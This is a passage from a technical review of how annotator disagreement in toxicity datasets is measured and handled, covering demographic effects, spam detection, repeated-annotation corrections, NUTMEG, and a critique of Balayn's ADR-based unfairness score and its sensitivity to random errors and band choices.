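If someone for whom religion is unimportant objects to 20% of comments, an otherwise similar person for whom it is very important would object to about 32%. A dataset that records only age, gender and education would miss this substantial difference. It would also miss the effect of having been harassed, although participants answered the harassment question after the rating exercise, which may have influenced their answers.

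Odds of this kind measure only how strict a group is. Men and women could object to the same number of comments but to different ones, so the result for gender does not show that they agree.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared several datasets. For each one, they computed alpha and fitted a regression that predicts ratings from demographics. One of the datasets is POPQUORN, whose annotators rated texts for offensiveness or politeness and gave their age, race and education.

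| Dataset and question | Items | Annotators per item | Alpha | Trait with the largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, safety | 350 | 123 | 0.24 | Race |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | 107,620 | 4.7 | 0.27 | Age |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 | 8.7 | 0.29 | Age |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 | 6.7 | 0.44 | Race |

No trait consistently has the largest effect, even within POPQUORN. In the two analyses of the toxicity survey, Xu and colleagues found the largest coefficient for age, while Kumar and colleagues found larger effects for religion and LGBTQ+ identity. The regressions differ in design, and a single small category can produce the largest coefficient. An auditor who relies on an earlier study to choose only one or two traits to collect may therefore choose the wrong ones.

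Averages over random comments can also hide differences that appear only when a comment concerns the annotator's own group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six annotations for each of 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. For each post, three annotators belonged to the group it was about (the ingroup) and three did not (the outgroup). All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, so the outgroup had to guess at other people's reactions.

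The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when the outgroup misses harm that the ingroup identifies, and "amplified harm" when the outgroup sees harm in a post that the ingroup considers benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but missed harm was more common for posts about Asians. A classifier trained mostly on the outgroup's labels could therefore remove too many posts about women and too few about Asians.

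The 27.5% is hard to interpret because trios can disagree by chance. If 30% of people in each group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of a random ingroup trio and a random outgroup trio would differ 34% of the time, even though the groups hold identical views. The imbalance between missed and amplified harm is better evidence, since chance would produce both equally often. The terms "missed" and "amplified" also assume that the ingroup is right. Suvarna and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that ingroup annotations should be the gold standard for toxicity, which places them at the "expert-driven" end of Fleisig and colleagues' spectrum.

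### Quality scores that rely on agreement

Researchers usually try to remove careless annotators before they interpret dissent. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 annotators, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. Speed is a useful check because it does not depend on the annotator's opinions, although a fast annotator may still be sincere. Without timing data, researchers have to judge annotators by their answers.

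CrowdTruth, a framework for analysing crowdsourced annotations, gives each annotator, item and answer option a quality score. An annotator's score is the product of two averages: how closely their annotations match those of each other person who judged the same items, and how closely they match the rest of the crowd's combined answer to each item. The scores also weight one another, so disagreement lowers an annotator's score more on a clear item than on an unclear one, and agreement with a highly rated annotator counts for more.

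Balayn applied CrowdTruth to the two-class version of the Wikipedia data. To check the framework's quality scores, she rated the work of 30 annotators herself, and her ratings closely matched. But she had chosen people with very high or very low scores, where good and bad work are easiest to tell apart. Those who scored below 0.5 all seemed to answer at random or give the same label every time. She treated these people, about 50 of the 4,301 annotators, as spammers and removed their roughly 18,000 annotations. She kept another 100 or so who scored between 0.5 and 0.65, who gave some random answers but mostly correct ones.

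Balayn wanted to separate people who make occasional mistakes from people with valid minority views, but found that their scores did not distinguish them. She also could not remove only the mistaken annotations of an otherwise careful person. Both problems arise because the score measures agreement, so a slip and a sincere objection to the same comment lower an annotator's score by the same amount. In the imaginary data, Eve gets a poor score whether she is careless or has an unusual idea of toxicity.

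Some disagreement arises because a comment is ambiguous without its context. Five of ten Wikipedia annotators rated "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking" toxic, but a reader who doesn't know who wrote it to whom cannot tell whether it is an insult or a joke. Balayn recommends showing annotators the surrounding conversation, though this may not reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues added machine-written replies around their posts, disagreement between ingroup and outgroup fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups.

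ADR is even worse than CrowdTruth at finding spammers. Most Wikipedia comments are harmless, so a person who clicks "not toxic" every time will usually match the majority. Balayn and colleagues found that such people inflated the proportion of annotators who appeared to agree closely with the majority vote.

Balayn reports that, once the 50 suspected spammers were removed, 51% of annotators differed from the majority about 15% of the time, 34% about 20% of the time, and 4.5% more often than that. The remaining 10.5%, about 400 people by her count, always agreed with it. A workshop paper she wrote with colleagues the same year describes the same step but says that only 0.09% always agreed, which would be four of some 4,250 annotators. The two figures cannot both be right. The smaller one looks like a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case it means 9%, or about 380 people, which is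 close to the thesis's figure.

Balayn infers that even a highly accurate model of the majority vote would suit at most 10% of its users, because under her strict definition of fairness a model fails a user if it contradicts them even once. Most annotators differed from the majority on only one in every five to seven comments, and some of those differences must be mistakes. Sorting annotators by ADR to see whom a classifier fails will also put careless annotators in the same band as those who sincerely disagree.

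### Asking the same person twice

Annotators are less likely to repeat a slip than an opinion. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this difference to estimate how much dissent is stable. They define an annotator's primary label for an item as the one the person would give most often if they judged it repeatedly, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. They call the chance that an annotation differs from the primary label *p*<sub>flip</sub>, written *p* below.

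Nobody can observe *p* directly, but some datasets show the same item to the same annotator twice. With two possible labels, the answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label. The rate of self-disagreement *r* is therefore

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Few annotators see the same item often enough for an individual estimate, so Gordon and colleagues pool items on which annotators are divided to a similar degree. They applied the method to a later Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, with 100,696 repeated annotations. On comments where 55% to 60% of annotators gave the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.18.

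The next step corrects the split on each item. If a share *s*\* of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually answer "toxic" is

*s* = *s*\*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*\*)*p*, so *s*\* = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, this gives (0.60 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.65. (The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, which does not follow from its formula.) The correction enlarges the majority because the four dissenting annotations probably include more slips than the six majority ones. If the share of dissenters is no larger than *p*, the method treats them all as noise.

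Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected split and score a classifier against them. Their headline result, a fall in toxicity AUC from .95 to .73, compares two different classifiers. The best published model scored .95 against the usual single labels. The .73 is for an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority vote, which would score 1 against those single labels. A model they trained fell from .973 to .726. For comparison, an ideal classifier for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses still achieved 99.7% accuracy after the correction.

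Removing slips made only a modest difference on toxicity. The ideal classifier scored .70 against the uncorrected individual annotations, so most of its shortfall seems to come from stable disagreement. That conclusion depends on the estimate of *p*. For datasets without repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's annotations from those of people who annotate similarly, and treat the prediction errors as slips. This alternative gave an AUC of .81 on the Jigsaw data.

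They also tested the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times, taking the most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction moved measured accuracy 27% closer to its true value and AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained.

Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a sincere opinion. A person who misunderstands the question the same way twice appears to have a stable view, as does a spammer who always clicks "not toxic". Someone who wavers over a borderline comment may accept either answer, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a classifier no credit for the one that person gives less often. Because the method corrects the split of labels on each item, it also cannot show which dissenters made a mistake.

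Even so, much of the dissent that ADR counts may be inconsistency. The average *p* in the Jigsaw data was 0.12. If the Wikipedia annotators were as inconsistent, a person with an ADR of 15% would have a stable disagreement with the majority on only about 4% of comments, and a person with an ADR of 20% on about 10%. This rough calculation probably overestimates inconsistency, because the Jigsaw project collected extra annotations for the most uncertain comments, where people contradict themselves more often.

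### Looking for errors within each group

Group membership can also help distinguish opinion from error. If most women who judge a comment call it toxic and most men do not, the women's answers are unlikely to be random errors. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use this idea in a statistical model called *NUTMEG*. An earlier model, MACE, assumed that each item has one correct label and estimated how often each annotator fails to give it. NUTMEG allows each group to have its own correct label. It assumes that an annotator either gives their group's label or "spams", meaning they answer from a personal habit such as always choosing "not toxic". The model estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's reliability from the annotations alone.

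Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 annotators, four-fifths of them in a majority group, and had five annotators judge each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed more often, conventional methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which tends to rate annotators as unreliable when they hold a minority opinion. The simulation gave everyone in a group the same opinion of each item, as NUTMEG assumes, so these results show how well it performs when its assumptions hold.

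Real groups are less uniform. On POPQUORN's politeness ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's distribution of answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw annotations. There was no significant difference on the offensiveness ratings, and Ivey and colleagues conclude that offensiveness in this dataset does not vary systematically by group. Yet Xu and colleagues found age was a notable predictor of the same ratings. Both can be true if age shifts people's ratings a little while individual differences within each age group are much larger.

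NUTMEG's main weakness is that it treats those individual differences as spam. It counts any departure from the group's label against the annotator, so a woman who sincerely disagrees with most women looks unreliable. The model stops the majority from outvoting a minority group, but it discounts dissenters within the group much as a majority vote would.

It also needs enough members of each group to judge each item. In the simulations, when a group made up 30% of the annotators, five annotations per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, more than 15 were needed. The Wikipedia data have only ten annotations per comment, which is too few for small groups such as the over-60s.

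## Scoring a classifier by how often annotators dissent from the majority

ADR does not separate sincere dissent from careless answers, but it offers a quick check on whether a classifier serves dissenters worse than other people. In 2018, Balayn and colleagues grouped the Wikipedia annotators into bands by ADR and displayed a classifier's accuracy for each band. Later that year, Balayn's thesis reduced such displays to two scores. Balayn and colleagues presented the method in 2019 as a measure of opinion exclusion.

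### How the measure works

An auditor groups annotators into bands, each covering a range of ADRs. The auditor then computes the classifier's performance for each annotator, treating that person's annotations as the correct answers, and averages the results within each band. The mean of the band averages is the performance score, and their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that mean) is the unfairness score.

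In the example with five imaginary annotators, suppose a classifier calls comment 2 toxic and the other three comments not toxic. It matches three of Ana's four annotations, three of Ben's, two of Chloe's, all four of Dan's and two of Eve's. Ana and Ben form one band (ADR 0), Chloe and Dan another (0.25), and Eve is alone in the last (0.75). The band averages are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, so the unfairness score is 0.12 and the performance score is 0.67. The classifier is right twice as often for Dan as for Chloe, which the middle band's average does not show.

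Balayn and colleagues chose ADR because they assumed that a conventional classifier's outputs resemble the majority vote. If so, the people it fails are those who often dissent from the majority. They also list five requirements for a measure of unfairness. The measure should quantify unfairness, quantify general performance, not depend on the evaluation dataset, work with whatever performance measure suits the application, and give some insight into the causes of unfairness.

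Opinion exclusion concerns individual users, so accuracy can also be measured for each annotator instead of each band. Balayn plotted these accuracies and found inequality between annotators but no clear difference between the models she compared. The plots also depended heavily on which comments were in the test set and did not show what caused the inequality.

She settled the remaining details by experiment. She tried between 1 and 13 bands and adopted around ten, where the scores were stable. A single band always gives an unfairness score of 0, because there is nothing to compare it with. She also considered the range, which is the gap between the best-served and worst-served bands. It behaved much like the standard deviation, but it depends on only two bands, so one unreliable result from a band with few annotators can distort it. She preferred the mean of the bands to the lowest band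 average because the mean was less sensitive to the number of bands.

In the thesis version, Balayn also computes the deviation and the mean separately for toxic and non-toxic annotations, then averages the two results. Most annotations in the Wikipedia data are "not toxic", so plain accuracy can be high even if a classifier misses most of what people find toxic. Pooling the classes would also make a classifier look unfair if it treated all bands alike but handled one class better than the other.

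### Tests on the Wikipedia data

Balayn and colleagues demonstrated the measure on two classifiers. Both use logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. They trained one on majority votes. They trained the other on the separate annotations and gave it each annotator's age, gender and education as extra inputs, so that it could give different people different outputs. The unfairness score was 0.07 for the majority-vote classifier and 0.04 for the other, and the performance score was 0.68 for both. The second classifier was still least accurate for the people who dissented most.

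Since the performance scores are equal, the second classifier's lower unfairness score did not come from performing worse overall. However, the two classifiers differ in both training data and inputs, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. Experiments in the thesis suggest that the two changes had different effects. When Balayn added demographics to a classifier already trained on separate annotations, its performance score rose but the bands became less equal. She also suspects that separate annotations help partly because they provide more training examples, with ten annotations for every majority vote.

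Balayn compared four logistic regression classifiers: one trained on majority votes, one on separate annotations, and two that also used demographics, encoded in different ways. They performed almost identically on conventional measures, with an overall accuracy of 69% for all four and F1 scores from 0.664 to 0.674. She concluded that averaging over the whole test set had hidden differences between them, because gains on some comments cancelled losses on others.

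Another possibility is that the models hardly differed. Balayn's case for her measure is circular, because she expected the classifiers with demographic inputs to be fairer, chose the details of the measure partly by whether its scores matched that expectation, and then took the match as a sign that the measure was valid. The scores of 0.07 and 0.04 describe two classifiers, but they are weak evidence that the measure detects unfairness in general.

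Her objection to overall averages is still sound, and it applies to current practice. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems predict how individual annotators will label an item. For unordered categories, the organisers score these predictions by the average error rate, which is the share of an item's annotators whose labels the system gets wrong, averaged over all items. This rate does not show whether the errors are spread evenly across annotators or fall mostly on the same few people.

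### Why a worse classifier can look fairer

The unfairness score has a serious weakness, which a short derivation makes clear. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a classifier departs from the majority vote on a share *e* of comments, regardless of who dissents on them. It matches an annotator in two situations. Either both side with the majority, which happens on a share (1 − *e*)(1 − ADR) of that person's comments, or both depart from it, which happens on a share *e* × ADR. With only two labels, two departures from the majority always agree. The annotator's accuracy is therefore

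(1 − *e*)(1 − ADR) + *e* × ADR = (1 − *e*) − ADR(1 − 2*e*).

When *e* is 0, each extra point of ADR lowers the classifier's accuracy for an annotator by a full point. As *e* grows towards 0.5, the factor (1 − 2*e*) shrinks and the bands move closer together, so random errors reduce the unfairness score. The table shows the effect for four imaginary bands.

| Classifier | ADR 0.05 | ADR 0.15 | ADR 0.25 | ADR 0.35 | Mean | Deviation |
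|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority (*e* = 0) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Departs on 10% of comments (*e* = 0.1) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Departs on 20% of comments (*e* = 0.2) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tosses a coin (*e* = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The classifier with *e* = 0.2 has a better unfairness score than the classifier that copies the majority, but it is less accurate for every band, including the people who dissent most. These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct the experiment on the Wikipedia data. The third row happens to match the published scores of the majority-vote classifier, but the bands are invented, and Balayn and colleagues tested on resampled data.

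Other fairness measures that reward equality have the same problem. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a system more equal by serving the better-off groups worse, which does nothing directly for the others. Random errors are worse still here, because they reduce accuracy for anyone with an ADR below 0.5.

Something similar may have happened in the thesis. Balayn trained a classifier with demographic inputs twice, choosing its settings once by overall accuracy and once by a combination of the two ADR scores. The second version had a lower deviation (0.061 against 0.074) but also a lower band mean (0.57 against 0.61), while overall accuracy was 77% for both. She had given the mean three-fifths of the weight in the combination to avoid selecting classifiers that were fair but very inaccurate.

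The trade-off was larger when the new classifier was compared with one trained on majority votes, which had a deviation of 0.083 and a band mean of 0.64. The new classifier's lower deviation is a gain in fairness by Balayn's definition. But its band mean was seven percentage points lower, so accuracy must have fallen by that much or more in at least one band.

Real classifiers do not make errors at random, although the derivation assumes they do. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three language models on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. All three models matched the majority vote on about 69% of posts. They matched it on 80% to 83% of unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of disputed ones, so they departed from the majority at least twice as often when annotators disagreed.

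To allow for this, let *a* be the classifier's rate of departure on comments where an annotator sides with the majority, and *b* its rate where the annotator dissents. The person's accuracy becomes

1 − *a* − ADR(1 − *a* − *b*).

If the classifier departs from the majority mostly on disputed comments, *b* is larger than *a*, and some of its departures match the dissenters' labels. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.40, the four imaginary bands have accuracies of 0.83, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.69. The people with an ADR of 0.35 do slightly better than the 0.65 they would get from a copy of the majority vote, and everyone else does worse than they would with that copy. The lower deviation (0.05) therefore reflects a real transfer of accuracy to the dissenters, although the classifier may have no information about them. With three labels the benefit is less certain, because a departure from the majority can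 also contradict the dissenter. On HateXplain's disputed posts, only about 30% of the models' outputs matched an annotator in the minority.

The formula also shows why an unfairness score means little without the performance score. The deviation is 0 whenever *a* + *b* = 1, which is true both of a coin toss (*a* = *b* = 0.5) and of a classifier that predicts every person's annotations perfectly (*a* = 0, *b* = 1).

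### The majority vote as a baseline

An auditor can guard against this weakness by scoring the majority vote as if it were a classifier and using the result as a baseline. This requires no training, since the votes are already in the dataset. If the performance measure is accuracy, the baseline for each annotator is 1 − ADR. For any other measure, the auditor can compute the baseline in the same way as the classifier's score.

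It is most useful to compare the scores band by band. A classifier includes opinions that the majority vote excludes only if it beats the baseline for some of the people who dissent. In the table above, the classifier with *e* = 0.2 falls short of the baseline in all four bands, so its lower deviation does not count in its favour. The classifier that departs mostly on disputed comments beats the baseline in one band. An auditor can then ask whether that gain justifies the losses elsewhere, which cannot be determined from the scores.

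A baseline could change how one of Balayn's results is interpreted. For annotators who dissented on 30% to 40% of comments, accuracy rose from 59% with a conventional classifier to 64% with one that used demographics (the conclusion of the thesis gives 66%). She calls this an important improvement for people whom models usually ignore. But copying the majority vote would by definition match these annotators on 60% to 70% of their annotations. The comparison is rough because she had resampled the data to include more unpopular annotations, which lowers the baseline. Scoring the majority vote on the same resampled data would show whether the new classifier did any better for these annotators.

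The baseline uses the actual votes on the test comments, which a classifier has to guess from the text, so it is not a target for every classifier. A classifier with a lower mean than the baseline may still be the best available, but it should not get credit for equality that results from its mistakes.

### The scale of the score and the choice of bands

The deviation cannot reach 1, although Balayn states that it can, for example if there are two bands and the classifier is always right for one and always wrong for the other. The population standard deviation in that example is 0.5, because each band is 0.5 away from the mean, and no set of values between 0 and 1 can have a larger one. Her formula is for a sample and divides by one less than the number of bands, which raises the maximum to 0.71 for two bands and 0.53 for ten.

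This matters because the thesis subtracts the deviation from 1 so that higher scores mean more fairness. Balayn and Bozzon do the same in a companion paper, where 0.07 and 0.04 become 0.93 and 0.96. (Their table gives the hypothetical perfect classifier a 0, which should be a 1 on this scale.) In the four-band example, a classifier that always sides with the majority would score 0.89, even though its accuracy ranges from 95% for one band to 65% for another. A reader who expects scores from 0 to 1 could miss such gaps, because they would probably consider a score like 0.93 close to ideal.

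The score also gives every band equal weight, however few people it contains. In the thesis, 64% of users very often agreed with the majority, while the band with an ADR between 0.3 and 0.4 contained 0.38% of users, or roughly 15 people. Equal weights keep large bands from outweighing small ones, which suits a measure of exclusion. They also make the performance score differ from the accuracy a typical user experiences, and they let a handful of people strongly influence both scores.

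The example with imaginary annotators shows how much equal weights can change the result. The classifier differed from the majority vote only on comment 3. Copying the majority vote would have given the same performance score (0.67) and a worse unfairness score (0.31 instead of 0.12). However, average accuracy across the five people was higher for the majority vote (0.75) than for the classifier (0.70). The performance score doesn't reflect this difference because the bands have equal weight, so Eve, who gained from the change, counts as much as Ana and Ben together.

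The position of the band edges also matters. Balayn had to merge the bands above 0.5 in one analysis because they contained too few annotators. She also reported scores for the full range of ADR in her data, up to 0.39, and for a shorter range that stopped at 0.30. For the classifier trained on majority votes, using the shorter range reduced the deviation from 0.083 to 0.058. Keeping the full range but switching to the classifier that used demographics reduced it to 0.061. Leaving out the strongest dissenters therefore improved the score slightly more than changing the classifier did.

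### Does the score depend on the dataset?

Balayn and colleagues wanted their measure to be independent of the evaluation dataset, and they say it meets their requirements. They argue that scores from different datasets are comparable if the bands cover the same ranges of ADR. Weighting the bands equally does remove one source of dependence. If two datasets have annotators in the same bands but in different proportions, a classifier with the same accuracy in each band gets the same scores on both.

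But many datasets will not have annotators in the same bands. Suppose the dataset in the four-band example gains one annotator with an ADR of 0.45, who forms a fifth band. For a classifier that copies the majority, the deviation rises from 0.11 to 0.14 and the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.75, although the classifier has not changed. Balayn and Bozzon acknowledge that the range of the groups can have a large effect, and they recommend reporting the range. They add that if the dataset had contained only the annotators who mostly agree with the majority, both of their classifiers would have appeared unbiased.

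ADR depends on how many people judge each item. If all annotators answered by tossing a coin, the average ADR would be 0.25 with three annotators per item, because a person dissents from the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer. With eleven per item, it would be 0.38. The same people would fall into different bands, so a score from HateXplain, which has three annotators per post, is hard to compare with one from the Wikipedia data.

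The selection of comments has a similar effect. Balayn and colleagues (2018) resampled the Wikipedia data in two ways. When they gave disputed and undisputed comments equal weight, the display showed lower accuracy for people with a high ADR. When they balanced the data by demographics instead, the gap was no longer clear. Because the score depends on how the dataset is sampled, an auditor should use it mainly to compare classifiers on the same annotations, with the same bands.

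The more recent *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. It measures how strongly a person disagrees with others by taking the share of the other annotators who gave a different answer on each item the person judged, then averaging those shares. The coin-tossing annotators would average 0.5 on this measure, no matter how many of them judged each item.

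They applied it to 46 English datasets, including the Wikipedia comments, and 15 algorithms, most of which predict individual people's annotations. They fitted a regression that relates each person's disagreement to the size of the algorithm's errors for that person, instead of forming bands. They computed disagreement from the training data and errors from separate test data. This is better than computing both from the same annotations, where a careless answer can both raise a person's ADR and lower the measured accuracy.

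The algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. There was no significant evidence of larger errors for people who had contributed fewer annotations. The pattern that Balayn and colleagues found in one dataset in 2018 therefore seems general, and it persists in algorithms designed to predict individuals. Lowmanstone and colleagues use the regression to compare people, not to rank algorithms by fairness. Ranking algorithms by the regression slope would have the same weakness as using the deviation across bands, because random errors flatten the slope too.

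### Grouping comments or annotations instead

ADR bands show which people a classifier fails, but not on which comments or opinions. Balayn and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the calculation with other groupings. An auditor can group comments by item ambiguity to see whether the classifier has trouble with those that divide people, or group individual annotations by popularity to see whether it ever predicts an unpopular opinion. Balayn and colleagues also tried CrowdTruth's quality scores for annotators and items, but dropped them because they gave similar results and took longer to compute.

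A classifier with one output per comment cannot score perfectly on either grouping, and its accuracy must fall as comments become more ambiguous. The effect is more extreme for popularity, where a classifier that copies the majority vote matches every annotation with a popularity above 0.5 and none below it. If half of the bands lie on each side, the deviation is 0.5, the highest possible population value. Grouping by popularity is therefore the most direct test of whether a classifier ever returns a minority's answer.

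The table gives Balayn's results for two of the classifiers discussed above, one trained on majority votes and one on separate annotations with demographic inputs. She had resampled the data so that popular and unpopular annotations were equally common.

| What the bands group | Deviation: majority votes | Deviation: annotations and demographics | Mean: majority votes | Mean: annotations and demographics |
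|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, by ADR | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Comments, by ambiguity | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Annotations, by popularity | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Annotators, by age, gender and education | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The results for popularity are the most favourable to the second classifier. Its deviation fell by a third while its mean rose slightly, so levelling down does not explain the smaller deviation. It must have returned more of the unpopular annotations and somewhat fewer of the popular ones. The improvement across ADR bands is less convincing because the mean fell so far.

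When annotators were grouped by demographics, the classifier that looked fairer on the other three groupings treated the groups far less equally than the one trained on majority votes. Balayn and Bozzon found the same reversal with their two classifiers. The deviation across demographic groups was 0.06 for the classifier trained on majority votes and 0.28 for the one trained on annotations with demographics. They attribute this to the uneven training data, since a classifier that distinguishes between groups learns more about the groups that supplied more annotations.

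## Comparing performance across demographic groups of annotators

ADR bands group annotators by how they voted. An auditor can use the same data to group them by gender, age or race instead, and check whether a classifier serves women worse than men, or Black annotators worse than White ones. The result depends heavily on what the auditor treats as a group's correct answer.

### Individual and group-majority scoring

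An auditor can score the classifier against each group member's own annotations and average the results (individual scoring), or score it against the group's majority vote (group-majority scoring). Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on every comment and the classifier always gives the group's majority answer. Its accuracy for the group is 100% by group-majority scoring and 60% by individual scoring, and 60% is the highest individual score that a classifier with one output per comment could reach.

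More generally, suppose there are two labels, a share *s* of the group sides with its majority on every comment, and the classifier matches that majority on a share *m* of comments. Its average accuracy for individual members is then

*ms* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) = (1 − *s*) + *m*(2*s* − 1).

The table applies this to two imaginary groups. Group A splits 90 to 10 on every comment and group B splits 60 to 40.

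| Classifier | Scoring | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches both majorities | Group-majority | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always matches both majorities | Individual | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Matches B's majority on only 80% of comments | Group-majority | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| Matches B's majority on only 80% of comments | Individual | 90% | 56% | 34 |

The first classifier matches the majority label of both groups on every comment, but individual scoring still gives it a gap of 30 points because the members of B disagree with one another. The second classifier differs from B's majority on a fifth of the comments, which lowers B's individual score by only four points. In a divided group, the factor 2*s* − 1 is small, so individual scores change little with how often the classifier matches the group's majority.

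Group-majority scoring reacts fully, but it ignores the 40% of B who dissent. It also needs enough annotators from each group to label each comment. If 60% of all women would call a comment toxic, a vote among three random women comes out "toxic" only 65% of the time, so even a classifier that correctly predicts the majority view among all women will often be marked wrong. An auditor can report both scores and add a baseline for individual scoring, which is how often each group's majority vote matches its members' labels. In the example, the baselines are 90% and 60%, so the first classifier does not fall below the baseline for either group.

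A third option is to compare a model's predicted distribution of answers with the group's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) shows why this can matter, using a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two chose the middle one. Two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle point and one chose "very offensive". Both groups have the same average rating, but the women disagree far more among themselves. Occhipinti and colleagues measure how much of one distribution must move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. They convert the result to a similarity between 0 and 1, which is 0.75 for these men and women.

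### Training on one group and testing on another

If a classifier performs worse on women's annotations than on men's, it may have learned men's opinions, or women's annotations may be harder to predict. A train-by-test design can help separate these explanations. Researchers train one classifier on each group's annotations and test every classifier on every group's annotations. If the groups hold distinct views that a classifier can learn, each group should do best with the classifier trained on its own annotations.

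Binns and colleagues applied this design to men and women in the Wikipedia data. For each comment, they drew ten ratings at random from those given by women, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same for men and for a balanced mix. They repeated this to produce ten training sets of each kind, and trained a logistic regression classifier on each of the 30 sets. Because the labels are group averages, this is a form of group-level scoring.

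When tested on women's labels, classifiers trained on men's labels had a true positive rate of 0.42, and those trained on women's labels had a rate of 0.43. When tested on men's labels, the rates were 0.46 and 0.47. With either training set, the classifiers caught about four fewer of every 100 toxic comments when women's collective judgement defined toxicity than when men's did. True negative rates were similar.

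The lower true positive rate for women means that the classifiers miss more toxic comments. Binns and colleagues describe it as "more false positives" for women, meaning that the classifiers wrongly flag speech that women do not find offensive. Their numbers do not support that description, because more false positives would have lowered the true negative rate.

One paper reports that women's average scores were 0.043 lower than men's and concludes that women found the comments less toxic. This conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of the rating scale, on which −2 means "very toxic", so lower scores are stricter judgements. *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* (Excell and Al Moubayed, 2021) found a similar difference of 0.048 in the same data, and also found that women labelled 1.72% more comments toxic. The correction matters because a platform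 that wanted to serve these women better would have to flag more comments, whereas the first paper's conclusion suggests flagging fewer.

Classifiers trained on women's annotations had the same gap, so it does not show that the classifiers learned men's opinions. Women's annotations may be harder to predict. Binns and colleagues found less agreement among women (an alpha of 0.468, against 0.494 for men). Women also supplied only 34% of the annotations by Excell and Al Moubayed's count, or three to four per comment. Drawing ten ratings from three people adds no information, so the women's averages are noisier.

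Excell and Al Moubayed repeated the design with BERT, a neural language model that captures context better than word weights do. They also found lower true positive rates on women's annotations, whichever gender supplied the training data. Training on women's annotations raised the rate on both genders' annotations. However, they used no other measure for this comparison, and a classifier can raise its true positive rate just by flagging more comments.

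They also report that removing offensive words from the training data cut bias by 55.5% in a separate model, which predicts an annotator's gender from a comment that person called toxic. For the toxicity classifiers, removing these words hardly changed the gap between men's and women's annotations. The gap went from 6.9 to 6.4 points for the classifier trained on men's annotations and from 5.5 to 5.8 for the one trained on women's.

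Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, extended the design to race, age and politics. They showed people pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They collected new answers from 1,000 people, each of whom judged 20 pairs, and added an older dataset. They trained BERT classifiers on each annotator group's answers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure.

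The table gives the main results from all three studies as percentages. The last column shows how many percentage points a group gains, on average, from a classifier trained on its own members' labels instead of the other group's. This calculation cancels out differences that affect both groups alike, such as one training set being larger.

| Study | Groups X and Y | Train X, test X | Train Y, test X | Train X, test Y | Train Y, test Y | Own-group gain |
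|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues (true positive rate) | Women, men | 43 | 42 | 47 | 46 | 0 |
| Excell and Al Moubayed (true positive rate) | Women, men | 79.9 | 76.8 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 0.7 |
| Lerner and colleagues (balanced accuracy) | Women, men | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | −0.8 |
| Lerner and colleagues (balanced accuracy) | Non-White, White | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 66.5 | 2.8 |
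| Lerner and colleagues (balanced accuracy) | Under 38, 38 and over | 60.5 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 0.9 |

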